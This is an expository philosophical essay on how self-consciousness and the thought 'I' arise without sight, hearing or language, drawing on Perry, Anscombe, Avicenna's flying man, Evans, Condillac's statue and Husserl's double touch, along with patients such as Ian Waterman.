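# Self-consciousness without sight, hearing or language, and how the body comes to stand for the self

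## What does it mean to think of oneself as "I"?

Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as oneself. The words "as oneself" are needed because people can be aware of themselves without knowing it, as when someone looks at an old photograph and doesn't realise that they are the child in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) uses this example and that of Oedipus, who in Sophocles' play knows of a prophecy that the son of Laius will kill Laius long before he realises that he is that son.

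In the seventeenth century, John Locke included this awareness in his definition of a person as a thinking being that can "consider it self as it self" at different times and places. David Hume later looked inward for the self and reported finding only perceptions, such as those of heat or cold, pain or pleasure, and never the one who had them. One answer to Hume is that he overlooked the body, which a person feels from within. On this view, the body they feel is the self.

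Most accounts of how children come to think of themselves as "I" rely on sight, hearing or speech. In these accounts, children learn to recognise their face in the mirror, notice a caregiver looking at them, and hear the word "I" and start to use it. But some children are blind, some are deaf and go years without access to a language, and a few grow up with neither sight nor hearing. Whether touch, movement and signals from inside the body could be enough for these children to become self-conscious depends on what "self-consciousness" means, and the word has at least four meanings.

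### Four senses of "self-consciousness"

The most basic form of self-consciousness is the minimal self, the awareness of being the one who has an experience. Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, which studies experience from the first-person point of view, hold that this awareness comes with every experience and needs no reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* quotes Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a man counting cigarettes. His mind is on the cigarettes, but if anyone asked what he was doing, he would answer at once, "I am counting." Critics doubt that infants, people in deep meditation or people with certain psychiatric disorders always have this awareness. Defenders reply that they mean only that an experience is present to the one who has it in a way that it is present to nobody else. In that sense, a newborn who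 can neither see nor hear has a minimal self as soon as it feels anything. This weaker claim is hard to refute because it says so little, and it therefore doesn't explain how anyone comes to think about themselves.

Awareness of one's own body includes body ownership, the sense that a body or limb is one's own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* distinguishes awareness of a body that is in fact one's own from awareness of that body as oneself. Philosophers disagree about whether feeling one's body from within amounts to awareness of it as oneself. Bill Brewer argues that it does, because I feel a pain that is plainly mine at a place in my body, and so I perceive that body as me. Michael Martin objects that if inner feeling presented the body as oneself, nobody could sensibly wonder whether they are identical to their body, as Descartes did. The objection has some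 force against Brewer, but it bears less on how self-consciousness begins, because Descartes could already think "I" when he raised his doubt.

A self-concept is a lasting representation of oneself that a person can call up without a particular sensation prompting it. At first it may contain very little, and an adult can lose most of what it contained. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, retells Hector-Neri Castañeda's example of a soldier who performs heroic deeds in battle and then develops amnesia from an injury. We would hesitate to say that this man knows who he is, but he could still think "I am thirsty" or "I wonder who I am".

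That last kind of thought is first-person thought, a thought about oneself as oneself, which English expresses with "I". Some philosophers reserve the word "self-consciousness" for people who can think this way and have the pronoun to express it, and so deny it to young children. Bermúdez (2024), in *Self-Consciousness*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, treats self-consciousness as a matter of degree and includes much simpler forms. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word, but whether and how the simpler forms lead to first-person thought is a substantive question.

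### The shopper who made the mess

*The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, by the philosopher John Perry (1979), gives the standard illustration of what is special about "I". Perry once pushed his cart round a supermarket, following a trail of sugar to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each circuit. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his cart.

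Perry had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He would put what he came to believe at the end as "I am making a mess", and only this belief explains why he stopped. The explanation is lost if "I" is replaced with another expression for the same man. "John Perry is making a mess" explains nothing unless he also believes "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". "The only bearded philosopher in the store is making a mess" has the same problem, and it could also be false of him while "I am making a mess" was true, since he might have shaved that morning and forgotten.

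In one variant of the example, there are mirrors at the ends of the aisle. Perry sees himself in one, takes the reflection for another man and thinks, truly, "he is making a mess". He then speeds up to catch him. Perry has a clear view of the right person and a true belief about him, but he still lacks the first-person thought. So seeing one's own body is not sufficient for that thought, though the example does not show whether it is necessary.

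Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that such cases reveal any deep tie between "I" and action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their argument, a man waiting for Jones at an airport will wave at a stranger only if he believes that the stranger is Jones, yet nobody concludes from this that "Jones" is a special kind of word. Perry likewise stops only when he believes that he is the shopper he was looking for. They may be right about action, but Perry learned something in that aisle that no name or description of him captures.

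Perry later argued in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that a person can act on information about themselves without a word for "I", or anything in the mind that works like one. He describes a man in a bar who sees a waiter put down a full mug of beer. The man learns that there is a beer in front of him, which is information about himself as well as the mug, and he reaches out and drinks. He needs no inner word for himself, because the arm that reaches is attached to the man who sees. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find the roots of "I" in people without language. But it also makes their behaviour harder to interpret, since a great deal of behaviour that looks self-conscious could be produced in the same way, with no first-person thought behind it.

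### The rule for "I", and what it leaves out

*Indexicals and Demonstratives* (Perry, 1997) gives the rule that an utterance of "I" designates the person who utters it. Because somebody must produce each "I", the word always has a person to refer to, and the speaker need not point at or describe anyone. There are awkward cases, such as a note reading "I am not here now" that one colleague leaves on another's door, but they do not matter much for what follows.

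The rule that "I" refers to whoever uses it leaves out self-consciousness. Elizabeth Anscombe made this point in 1975 by imagining a society in which everyone has two names. One is a letter from B to Z, marked on the chest for others to read. The other is marked on the inside of the wrist and is "A" for everyone. People use the chest letters to report others' actions and "A" to report their own. Each use of "A" therefore refers to the person using it, as the rule for "I" requires. But these people might be reporting on the body with that wrist as they would on any other, and never think of its actions as their own. Using a word correctly under this rule is therefore weak evidence of first-person thought, even when the word is a child's first "I".

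An obvious fix, to say that "I" is the word people use to refer to themselves *as themselves*, is true but explains nothing, because the italicised words are what needed explaining. Bermúdez calls this circularity the paradox of self-consciousness. He and others have explored a way out that starts from information instead of words. Introspection, autobiographical memory, the sense of where one is in relation to nearby things, and the feeling of one's own body can only provide facts about the person using them.

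### "My legs are crossed"

Philosophers call a judgement about oneself immune to error through misidentification when the person making it, on the grounds they have, cannot go wrong by mistaking someone else for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* (2011) explains this with the example of several people sitting round a small table. If one of them glances down, sees crossed legs and concludes "my legs are crossed", they could be wrong because the legs might belong to a neighbour. But if they feel that their legs are crossed without looking, they cannot sensibly ask, "Someone's legs are crossed, but are they mine?"

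Whether a judgement about oneself is immune to misidentification depends on its grounds, so the same sentence about one's legs can be immune when one feels them but not when one only sees them. Nobody mistakes whose posture they are feeling, but people can misidentify themselves by sight. The physicist Ernst Mach once stepped onto a bus, noticed a shabby-looking schoolmaster at the far end, and then realised he was looking at himself in a mirror.

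A judgment that has this immunity can still be wrong in other ways. Someone with numb legs may feel that their legs are crossed when they are straight. They are wrong about the position, but they have not confused themselves with another person. Morgan (2018), in *Thinking About The Body As Subject*, gives a mental parallel in which a person might mistake an itch for a pain but would not be mistaken about whose it was.

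Most philosophers who have written on the subject think that bodily judgements have only a lesser form of this immunity. They imagine a woman whose nerves are connected to a stranger's body, so that she feels crossed legs that are actually the stranger's. Her judgement "my legs are crossed" then seems open to misidentification, while "I am in pain" still seems immune. Morgan replies that the woman makes no identification that could be mistaken, because she judges directly from what she feels, without the further belief "the body I feel is mine". Morgan also argues that more demanding definitions of immunity fail to separate the bodily cases from the mental ones. This dispute matters little for how "I" develops, because human nerves in fact run to only one body, so a growing child never has to allow for such cases.

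The example shows that a person can know whose legs these are without eyes, a mirror or anyone's testimony, but it doesn't show that the feeling is enough for the thought "these are my legs". Immunity is a property of judgements, and only someone who can already think "my" can make that judgement. A cat also feels the position of its own legs and no others, but we would want more than that before crediting it with "I".

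### What is left without sight and hearing

A person who neither sees nor hears still has a good deal of information about themselves.

- Touch carries information about two things at once, the object and the patch of skin it meets. Thomas Reid observed in 1764 that a man who leans his head gently against a pillar feels hardness in the stone, while one who runs into it feels only a pain in his head. The skin also registers warmth and cold.
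- Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are and how they move. It depends on receptors in muscles, tendons and joints, and through it a person knows in the dark whether an elbow is bent.
- Balance comes largely from the inner ear, where three canals respond to movements of the head and two further organs to gravity. It tells a person which way is up and which way they are heading. These organs lie next to the organ of hearing, and some causes of deafness damage both.
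- Interoception is the sensing of signals from inside the body, such as heartbeat, breathing and hunger. Much of it concerns the whole person: a pinprick is at a fingertip, but thirst is not the thirst of any one part.
- Smell and taste mainly inform a person about other things, such as food, smoke or someone nearby. By Perry's reasoning about the beer they also inform indirectly about the person, for whoever smells smoke learns that there is smoke near *them*.

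None of these senses shows a person what they look like to others, and none measures size as directly as sight does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1980 finding that blind people represent the size of their own body parts less accurately than sighted people. This inaccuracy may matter for reaching, but it is less clear why it should matter for thinking "I".

### Without language, and how one thing stands for another

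"Without language" is less precise than "without sight". It can mean without speech, which is true of many deaf people who have a full language in sign. It can mean without speech or a sign language, as with a deaf child in a hearing family who cannot follow the speech and has met no signers. Such children often invent gestures, known as home sign, that their relatives partly understand. It can also mean without any language shared with anyone. A result about one of these groups does not carry over to the others. If a deaf signer who has never spoken thinks "I", that shows that the thought does not require speech, but not whether it requires language.

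Gestures and words are symbols, and this report later considers whether the body can be one too. One thing symbolises another for a person when that person uses it to think of the other thing or to direct someone's attention to it. A hunger pang accompanies an empty stomach and may cause a child to look for food, but it does not stand for the hungry child until someone uses it that way. A symbol need not contain what it stands for. A finger pressed to one's own chest can stand for the whole person, including what they did yesterday and what they fear.

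We can ordinarily test for a symbol by taking away the thing it stands for. A child who signs "dog" with no dog in the room is not just reacting to a dog. We can't take a person away from themselves, so the test for a symbol of the self, and for a self-concept, is whether the person can think of themselves when no itch, touch or hunger has drawn attention to their body.

### Survival, formation and sufficiency

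Whether "I" needs sight, hearing or language is really three questions. Can someone who already thinks of themselves as "I" still do so after losing one of these? Can someone who has always lacked one come to think of themselves as "I"? And which combinations of senses and abilities are enough?

Evidence about whether self-consciousness survives the loss of an ability is the easiest kind to get and to misuse, because it doesn't show whether self-consciousness could form without that ability. The patient known as K.C. lost the ability to recall episodes from his own past in an accident, but he appears to have remained self-conscious in other respects. This doesn't show that a child born without that ability would become self-conscious, because K.C. had years of such memories before the accident, and whatever they helped to build may have lasted. Similarly, a man who goes blind and deaf at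 forty keeps his language, his memories of faces and the habit of thinking "I", and can use them in a world he now knows mostly by touch. To learn how self-consciousness forms, we need to study people who lacked the ability or sense from the start, or nearly so. Helen Keller falls awkwardly between these cases, because she lost her sight and hearing in her second year.

Studying the loss of one channel at a time also can't show whether a person could do without several. Suppose that blind children come to think "I", and that deaf children do too. Then neither sight nor hearing is necessary on its own, but each may have made up for the lack of the other, and a child without both might not manage. If a person deafblind from birth thinks "I", then everything that reached them was sufficient in combination, including the people who held, fed and taught them, but their case alone doesn't show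 which of these influences were necessary. P. F. Strawson argued that people can ascribe experiences to themselves only if they can also ascribe them to others. If he was right, no set of channels is sufficient unless it gives a person access to other people, though his argument doesn't require seeing or hearing them.

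## Could someone with no bodily sensation still think "I"?

A person who can't see or hear still feels their body, so testing whether "I" depends on that feeling would mean removing it too. Nobody has done this completely to a conscious person, but philosophers have long imagined it. The most famous version is by Avicenna, a Persian philosopher and physician, who wrote it around 1027 in the section on the soul in his encyclopedia *The Healing*.

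### Avicenna's flying man

Avicenna asks readers to imagine themselves in the man's place. The man comes into existence all at once and perfectly formed. A veil keeps him from seeing anything. He hangs in the air, or in a void, and no breeze presses on his skin. His limbs are spread so that no part of him touches any other. A later passage in the same work, which *Selections on the Floating Man* gives in Michael Marmura's translation, adds that he hears nothing.

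Avicenna says this man would affirm without hesitation that he exists, but would not affirm that he has limbs, a heart or a brain, or even length, breadth and depth. If he could imagine a hand, he would not imagine it as part of himself or as something he needed in order to exist. Avicenna reasons that what the man affirms must be different from what he does not affirm, and concludes that the self is something other than the body.

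Avicenna claims in this passage that the man can think of himself while sensing nothing of his body, and that he therefore isn't his body. Only the first claim bears directly on whether "I" needs bodily sensation, and Avicenna offers little support for it. Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, point out that the man's awareness of himself is a premise of the argument, and that Avicenna trusts a perceptive reader to see that it is true. A reader who suspects that a mind needs something else to think about before it can think about itself may not find it obvious.

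Avicenna's scenario also removes less sensation than it seems to, because it excludes sight, hearing and touch but not proprioception or interoception. A man with his arms spread would ordinarily feel that they were spread. He might also feel a thumping in his chest, even without knowing that he had a heart. To make this a case of no bodily sensation at all, we have to remove these senses as well, and the more we remove, the less we can trust our intuitions about what he would think.

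### From "he does not affirm his body" to "he is not his body"

The standard objection to Avicenna's second claim is that a person can affirm the existence of something under one name but not under another. Someone may affirm that Cicero existed and have no opinion about whether Tully did, though Cicero was Tully. In the same way, the flying man might be a body and be aware of that body without knowing that it is a body.

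Adamson and Benevich think that Avicenna can answer this with his theory of essences. The Arabic word *dhāt*, which many translators render here as "self", can also mean "essence", and they argue that it does in this passage. On Avicenna's theory, anyone who has grasped what a thing essentially is, and who then considers one of its essential features, can't deny that the thing has that feature. Anyone who understands what a triangle is must accept that it has three sides, but they can understand it without thinking of its sides as equal, so equal sides aren't essential to it. If the flying man grasps his soul without any thought of a body, then a connection to a body isn't essential to the soul. The soul might still have a body, and might even always have one.

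This makes the argument valid, but it assumes that the man's bare awareness of himself captures what he essentially is. Adamson and Benevich acknowledge that it is generally hard to know whether a concept matches the essence of its object. The difficulty seems especially serious here because the flying man has had little time to learn about himself, whereas people recognised water for thousands of years without knowing what it was made of.

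Another defence of the flying man argument distinguishes knowing *that* something is so from knowing *someone*. In *Conscious Thought Under Sensory Deprivation*, Almotahari imagines a woman called Frederica who knows her neighbour, Stefani Germanotta, but has no idea that Stefani is Lady Gaga. Frederica doesn't know that Lady Gaga lives next door, but she does know Lady Gaga, because she knows Stefani. Almotahari takes the flying man to know himself in this second sense. The argument is then "I know myself directly, I do not know my body directly, so I am not my body". It has the same form as "Lady Gaga is famous, Jane Bloggs is not, so they are different people", which nobody would call a fallacy.

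But the same example makes the second premise harder to defend. Frederica knows Lady Gaga without knowing her *as* Lady Gaga. So if the flying man is his body, he may know his body directly without knowing it as a body, and nothing in the scenario rules this out. Almotahari replies that we get knowledge of our bodies through the senses, which the man isn't using, so it is hard to see how he could know his body directly. But anyone who thinks the man is his body will say that he knows it in whatever way he knows himself. So Avicenna has not shown that the self is separate from the body. This doesn't affect his first claim, since a man could be nothing more than a body and still think "I exist" without thinking of his limbs.

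### Anscombe's tank

Elizabeth Anscombe used a very similar case for a different purpose. In "The First Person" (1975) she imagines that she can no longer see or speak, that an anaesthetic has numbed her all over, and that she is perhaps floating in a tank of tepid water, unable to touch one part of her body with another. She tells herself, "I won't let this happen again!" The thought makes sense, and she has not lost her self-consciousness. Anscombe argues that this would be very hard to explain if "I" referred to anything.

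Anscombe's argument begins with two ways in which "I" cannot go wrong. If someone holds out a box and announces "This is all that is left of poor Jones", meaning a parcel of ashes, but the box is empty, "this" refers to nothing. "I" cannot fail in this way, because someone must be there to think it. Nor can people pick out the wrong person with it. A bishop might take a lady's knee for his own, she remarks, but "could he take the lady herself to be himself?" She concludes that if "I" refers, its object must be present to the thinker's mind whenever they think "I".

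In the tank, Anscombe can't sense her body, yet she can still use "I" as well as ever, so on this reasoning the word can't refer to her body. The only thing sure to be present is the thinking itself, which is what Descartes thought he was. But Anscombe finds his answer intolerable, because nothing guarantees that the thinker of one "I"-thought is also the thinker of the next, or even that there is only one thinker at a time. "How do I know that 'I' is not ten thinkers thinking in unison?" she asks. She avoids these absurdities by rejecting the assumption that produced them, that "I" is a word for referring to something.

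Anscombe held that she was a particular human being, not a bodiless mind or nothing at all, and that she would exist only as long as that human being did. She thought her "I"-thoughts were direct conceptions of what this living body was doing, its posture and what it was going to do, formed without first finding an object and then describing it. In the tank she could not think "this body", because she would have nothing for "this" to pick out. She could still have ideas of acting and moving, although it might strike her that perhaps she had no body.

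Most philosophers have found it incredible that "I" does not refer. The ordinary view, set out in Garret's *Anscombe and the First Person* (1994), is that "I" refers to the human being who utters it. This explains why "I am tired", said by Anscombe, is true exactly when Anscombe is tired. She accepted that rule about truth but held that it leaves out self-consciousness, and she illustrated this with a story about people who call themselves "A". Almotahari objects that even if reference doesn't explain what is special about "I", the word may still refer and have some further feature that does. *Re-reading Anscombe on 'I'* (2018) interprets her more mildly, as denying only that "I" refers in a demanding sense that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege.

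Whether someone with no bodily sensation could think "I" depends on whether a word that is guaranteed to refer must refer to something present to the mind. Noonan, in *The First Person and "The First Person"*, groups "I" with "here" and "now", words that pick something out automatically. If that is right, someone who senses nothing of themselves can still refer to themselves with "I", much as someone who has lost track of the time can still refer to the present moment with "now".

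### Evans's reply

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, gave the most developed answer to Anscombe in *The Varieties of Reference*, published in 1982, two years after his death. He too compares "I" with "here". A person with a blindfold, blocked ears and no feeling in their skin can still think "I wonder what it is like here". They perceive nothing of the place, but they are still thinking about that particular place. Evans argues that this is because they are still disposed to let anything they perceive determine what they think about "here". If the blindfold slipped and they saw a fire, they would think "there's a fire here" and run, without first working out which place they were seeing.

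The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans on First-Person Thought* explains that Evans holds "I" works in the same way. People are disposed to let certain kinds of information, such as a headache or the feeling of crossed legs, settle what they think about themselves. They are also disposed to act on those thoughts, as Perry did once he realised that he was the shopper with the torn sack. In the tank no information arrives and no action is possible, but the dispositions remain, so on this view the person can still think "I".

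Some critics object that Evans makes self-consciousness too much like perceiving an object that happens to be oneself. Zong (2017), in *Whatever Happened to Evans' Action Component?*, replies that they have overlooked half the theory. Evans wrote, "I do not move myself; I myself move", and Zong takes this to mean that people know what they are doing by deciding to do it, without having to observe it. This half of the theory fits Anscombe's example well, because "I won't let this happen again!" expresses an intention that one particular human being will have to carry out, by refusing to get into the tank next time. The word "again" also refers to what has happened to that human being before.

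Evans and Anscombe disagree about whether "I" refers, but both connect it to a living human being through what that person feels and does, and both think the connection survives numbness. Evans explains better how it survives, because he appeals to dispositions, which can persist when nothing triggers them. His reply therefore defeats the argument that "I" can't refer to a body one doesn't currently feel.

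But the reply is weaker if the numbness is permanent. Someone under anaesthetic will feel their legs again when it wears off. If disease had destroyed every sensory nerve and every nerve to the muscles, it would be odd to say that the person was still disposed to take in information from their legs. Evans could say that the brain keeps its old organisation and would respond if someone restored the nerves. Or he could say that the person's "I" no longer refers to anyone. He allowed that an "I"-thought can fail to refer, for instance if someone's feelings of their body came from one person and their introspection from another. But it is much harder to believe that the permanently numb patient's "I" fails to refer, since they can surely wonder, "What will become of me?"

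*Self Knowledge and Self Reference* (Howell, 2006) varies the case by putting an amnesiac in the tank. The man remembers no facts about himself and can't find any out, yet he still seems able to refer to himself. If he can, thinking "I" requires neither present sensation nor stored information about who one is. But he has lost only the facts, and he keeps his concepts, his language and the habits of thought he acquired before the amnesia.

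The flying man has no such past. He does have some of the dispositions Evans required, because his nerves work and he would feel his fingers if they touched. But Evans also required that people who think "I" understand themselves to be one object among many in a world that exists independently of them. Almotahari defends the logic of Avicenna's argument but doubts, on similar grounds, whether the case is possible. He suggests that to think "I", the man must appreciate the difference between "I think" and "it thinks", and that this may require an idea of a space in which he could move. The philosopher Charles Taylor observed that even "up" and "down" get part of their meaning from how a body would act under gravity. The flying man has never moved in such a space, unlike Anscombe, who had done so for decades before she imagined herself in a tank.

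### People who lost the feeling of their bodies

Most people feel much less of their bodies than they suppose. In a study by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants carried a device that beeped at random, and at each beep they said whether they had just been feeling anything in their left foot. Their answers varied widely, and one participant reported a sensation only 16 per cent of the time. William James, however, held that whatever else we know, we are also aware, however inattentively, of our body's position and condition. If he was right, ordinary cases can't show whether someone could still think "I" without that awareness.

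Disease occasionally removes much of a person's bodily sensation. In 1971 Ian Waterman, then nineteen, fell ill with what seemed an ordinary infection and lost all sense of touch and proprioception from the neck down. The nerves that carry commands to his muscles still worked, so he wasn't paralysed, but at first he could not control his movements. Over many months he taught himself to sit, stand and walk again by watching his limbs and planning each movement. The clinical neurophysiologist Jonathan Cole told his story in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991). Waterman still has to concentrate on moving, and if the lights go out while he is standing, he is liable to fall.

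Waterman never stopped thinking of himself as "I". He could recount what had happened to him, feel ashamed of his clumsiness and set himself the goal of walking. He did lose the immunity to misidentification that comes with feeling one's limbs, because he now often had to look to find out what his were doing.

Oliver Sacks described a woman, Christina, who lost almost all her proprioception but kept most of the feeling in her skin. She told him that her body felt "blind and deaf to itself", and her sense of owning it was badly damaged. Yet she reported this in the first person and knew that the loss was hers, so a damaged sense of owning one's body can leave first-person thought intact.

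Neither patient was in anything like Anscombe's tank. Waterman can still feel pain, heat, cold and fatigue, has normal sensation in his head and neck, and, most importantly, can see. His case shows that an adult can do without touch and proprioception in most of the body when sight partly replaces them. We can't infer that he would manage equally well without sight, and his difficulty in the dark shows how much he depends on it for moving, though not for thinking "I". When a screen hid his arms, he could no longer do ordinary practical tasks reliably, but Cole, Shaun Gallagher and David McNeill found in 2002 that he still gestured in time with his speech. So at least one connection between his thoughts and his body worked when he could neither see nor feel his gestures.

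### What happens in a real tank

Flotation tanks come closer to Anscombe's scenario, though only briefly. People float in the dark and quiet in very salty water at about skin temperature, which makes it hard to feel where the skin ends. In a controlled study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, Helena Hruby, Stefan Schmidt, Justin Feinstein and Marc Wittmann had fifty healthy adults spend 60 minutes in a flotation pool and, on another occasion, 60 minutes on a warm waterbed in a dark, quiet room, in random order. The waterbed served as a control because lying still in the dark could by itself produce odd experiences.

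Participants reported that their body's boundaries dissolved more after floating than after the waterbed, and that their sense of time was more distorted. They were also more relaxed, and less anxious and tired. A statistical analysis suggested that the loss of boundaries accounted for part of the fall in anxiety, although this kind of analysis can't show that one caused the other.

The participants could say afterwards that *their* boundaries had faded, which suggests that they had not lost track of whose experience it was. But the study didn't test first-person thought, and a questionnaire completed after floating can't show whether anyone was thinking "I" when the boundaries felt weakest. Floating can also make some bodily sensations more noticeable. In an earlier crossover study of 31 people with high sensitivity to anxiety, Feinstein and colleagues (2018) found that 90 minutes of floating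 made them *more* aware of their heartbeat and breathing than watching a nature film did. Because the tank removes much of the feeling of the body's surface but heightens awareness of sensations inside the body, it is a poor test of whether someone could think "I" without any bodily feeling.

### Could there be a thinker who had never sensed anything?

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks without any capacity to sense. Neither patients nor tanks can test this possibility. He says it follows that a lack of senses is not enough to show that large language models can't think.

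Logic and mathematics are natural subjects for such a mind, since following a proof doesn't require seeing or touching anything. Whether it could also think "I" depends on what that thought requires. If Avicenna is right that being the one who thinks is enough, a pure thinker could follow Descartes's reasoning from "I think" to "I exist". If Evans is right that thinking "I" requires an idea of oneself as one thing among others in space, it is hard to see how such a mind could get that idea from pure mathematics. Evans's requirement seems too strong as a condition on *every* "I"-thought, because the bare thought "I exist" doesn't appear to be about space. It is more plausible as a condition on the richer self-concept that humans have, which includes being somewhere and having a body that others can meet.

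Even if a pure thinker is possible, that doesn't tell us how a human child comes to think "I". The flying man can affirm his existence at the first moment only because Avicenna imagines him with a fully working mind, and Avicenna doesn't need to explain how such a mind could develop. Waterman, Christina and the people in the flotation study had all felt, moved and talked for years before their bodily sensation was lost or reduced. Like K.C.'s case, theirs is evidence about whether self-consciousness can survive a loss, not about how it forms. An adult can go on thinking "I" without constant input from touch and proprioception, though it might have been impossible to acquire that ability without them.

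## How does touch mark out one body as one's own?

A newborn, unlike Ian Waterman, has no long history of bodily feeling to draw on. Before it can think of itself as anything, something has to distinguish its body from the blanket, the cot and the arms that hold it. Touch can do this because touching one's own body produces a pair of sensations, known as double touch. Someone who rests a palm on their bare knee feels the knee with the palm and the palm with the knee. If they rest the palm on a table, they feel only the table. Sight doesn't distinguish one's own body in any obvious way, since a hand looks much the same whoever it belongs to. Philosophers have used double touch since the eighteenth century to explain how a mind discovers its body.

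### Condillac's statue

The best-known early version is in the *Traité des sensations* (*Treatise on the Sensations*), which the French philosopher Condillac published in 1754 and later revised. Condillac wanted to show that all human knowledge comes from sensation. He imagines a statue built like a human being that has never sensed anything, and works out what each sense would teach it. Unlike Avicenna's flying man, the statue has to learn everything through its senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Condillac was concerned here only with abilities people have before language.

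Condillac argues that smell, hearing and sight would never teach the statue that it has a body, because it would take a sound or a colour to be merely a state of itself. Touch can teach it, but only once the statue moves. The statue doesn't know that it has limbs, so it has no reason to move on purpose. But pain contracts its muscles, its arms flail, and eventually a hand lands on its chest. Hand and chest resist each other. Condillac thinks this feeling of solidity differs from every other sensation because it presents two things, each keeping the other out of its place. Yet the statue feels itself in both, as if it could say "It's me" of each. It can tell the two apart more easily if the hand is cold and the chest warm.

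So far the statue has found itself in several places without knowing that they belong together, because its hand has jumped from one to the next. When it slides the hand along its arm to its chest and head without a break, it feels what the English translation calls "a continuity of self at its fingertips". When the hand then touches some other object, the statue feels the same resistance but no sensation of being touched. Condillac imagines that the statue is astonished not to find itself in everything it touches, and stretches out its arms as if to look for itself further off.

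By the end of this process, the statue feels warmth in one part of itself and cold in another, whereas before it took itself to *be* the warmth or the cold. This partly answers Hume, who looked for a self and found only perceptions, because the statue has found something that has them.

Thomas Reid, who described the man leaning against the pillar, didn't believe sensations could teach anyone so much. He imagined a blind man who had lost every idea of shape, space and his own body, and asked whether sensations could restore them. In *Reid and Condillac on Sensation and Perception*, Grandi describes an early manuscript in which Reid considers a case very like Condillac's. The blind man runs his hand over his own face. He feels the effort, the bending of his joints, the touches in his hand and the matching touches in his face. Reid finds that all these together have not "the least Resemblance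 to my Idea of a Face". The man also couldn't work out how far his head is from his feet by timing his hand as it travels between them, because he would need to know the hand's speed, and nobody can have the idea of speed without already having the idea of space.

The philosopher Ryan Nichols objects that sensations needn't resemble the things they lead us to think of. Grandi answers that Reid would agree. Reid held that sensations prompt ideas of bodies because of how human nature is made, and denied only that anyone could *infer* those ideas from sensations alone. This seems right, and it defeats Condillac's larger ambition to build the idea of space from nothing. It is less damaging to double touch, because a baby, unlike Condillac's statue, can use the difference between one sensation and two even if its idea of space has another origin.

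A different gap in Condillac's story matters more here, which is that the statue can answer "It's me" only because it already has a "me" to recognise. Condillac more or less admits this when he writes that a child's self is at first concentrated in its soul and then spreads through the parts of its body. If so, double touch explains how someone discovers which body is theirs, but not how they first came to think of themselves.

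### Husserl and Merleau-Ponty on two hands

Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, distinguishes the body as a physical thing, with a size and a weight, from the lived body (*Leib*), which a person feels and moves from within. He draws this distinction in the second volume of his *Ideas*, usually known as *Ideas II*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* counts among the most important of the extensive writings on the body that he left unpublished.

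Husserl's main example is one hand touching the other. The right hand feels the left as a smooth, soft, warm thing. The left hand also has sensations, spread over the skin where the right hand presses, and these aren't properties of a thing the way smoothness is. Husserl coined the word *Empfindnisse* for sensations felt as located in the body. They also occur when a person feels other things. *The Site of Affect in Husserl's Phenomenology* gives the examples of a rough surface, which comes with a sensation of texture in the hand, and a fire, whose warmth comes with warmth in the body. But when one hand touches the other, both hands have these sensations.

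Sight has nothing like this. An eye doesn't see itself seeing, and someone who looks at a red wall doesn't feel red in the eye. Husserl concluded that a subject with sight alone "could not at all have an appearing body". It might see an object that was always nearby and that it could move at will, but it would feel nothing in it.

If Husserl is right, a child born blind lacks nothing that the lived body depends on. But his claim is about sight alone, and it doesn't follow that touch alone would be enough. Husserl also gave movement a large role. Zahavi explains in *Husserl's Phenomenology* that Husserl thought people experience space and the things in it through the movements of the eye, the hand and the walking body. It is also unclear how much a subject with only sight would be missing. An object that moves whenever one wants it to and never goes away already stands out from everything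 else in view. Husserl has to say that even this object would not be a body of one's own.

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who drew on Husserl's manuscripts, thought that when one hand touches the other, the two take turns touching and being touched. Condillac's statue, by contrast, feels itself equally in hand and chest at the same moment. Tanaka (2026) explains in *Aidification of the self* that if the left hand is exploring the right and stops moving, the right may begin to feel the left instead. The body tries to touch itself while it is touching, and so begins what Merleau-Ponty called "a sort of reflection". Tanaka takes this to be the bodily root of the relation between "I", the one who thinks, and "me", the one thought about.

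People can easily check the alternation between touching and being touched for themselves. It resembles reflection, in which someone thinking about the weather starts to think about their own thinking, but the resemblance doesn't explain how anyone gets from touch to reflection. A dog that scratches its ear also touches and is touched. Tanaka thinks the step to reflection requires other people, partly because nobody can see their own face and so must learn how it looks from those who can. That argument is about the face's appearance, though, and a hand can find the face without help, even before birth.

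### Three touches in the dark

The difference that double touch makes is easiest to see in an example. A baby lying in the dark may put its hand on its cheek, someone else may touch the baby's cheek with a finger, or the baby's hand may land on the blanket.

| What happens | Motor command to the arm | Signal from the hand | Signal from the cheek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own hand on own cheek | Yes | Touch | Touch, at the same moment |
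| Another person's finger on the cheek | No | None | Touch |
| Own hand on the blanket | Yes | Touch | None |

When a baby touches its own cheek, its hand and cheek both register the touch. When another person touches its cheek, only the cheek does, and when its hand touches the blanket, only the hand does. It takes both signals together to distinguish the baby's body from the world, because either one alone could also come from contact with another person or an object.

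Two touches can also coincide by accident, as when a blanket brushes the baby's cheek just as its hand hits the side of the cot. But accidental pairs soon stop matching, while the two sensations of a real double touch continue to change together. If the baby presses harder, both grow stronger, and if it slides its hand towards its ear, both move. So the baby needs many occasions and a nervous system that keeps track of which signals go together, but it doesn't need to recognise anything the first time.

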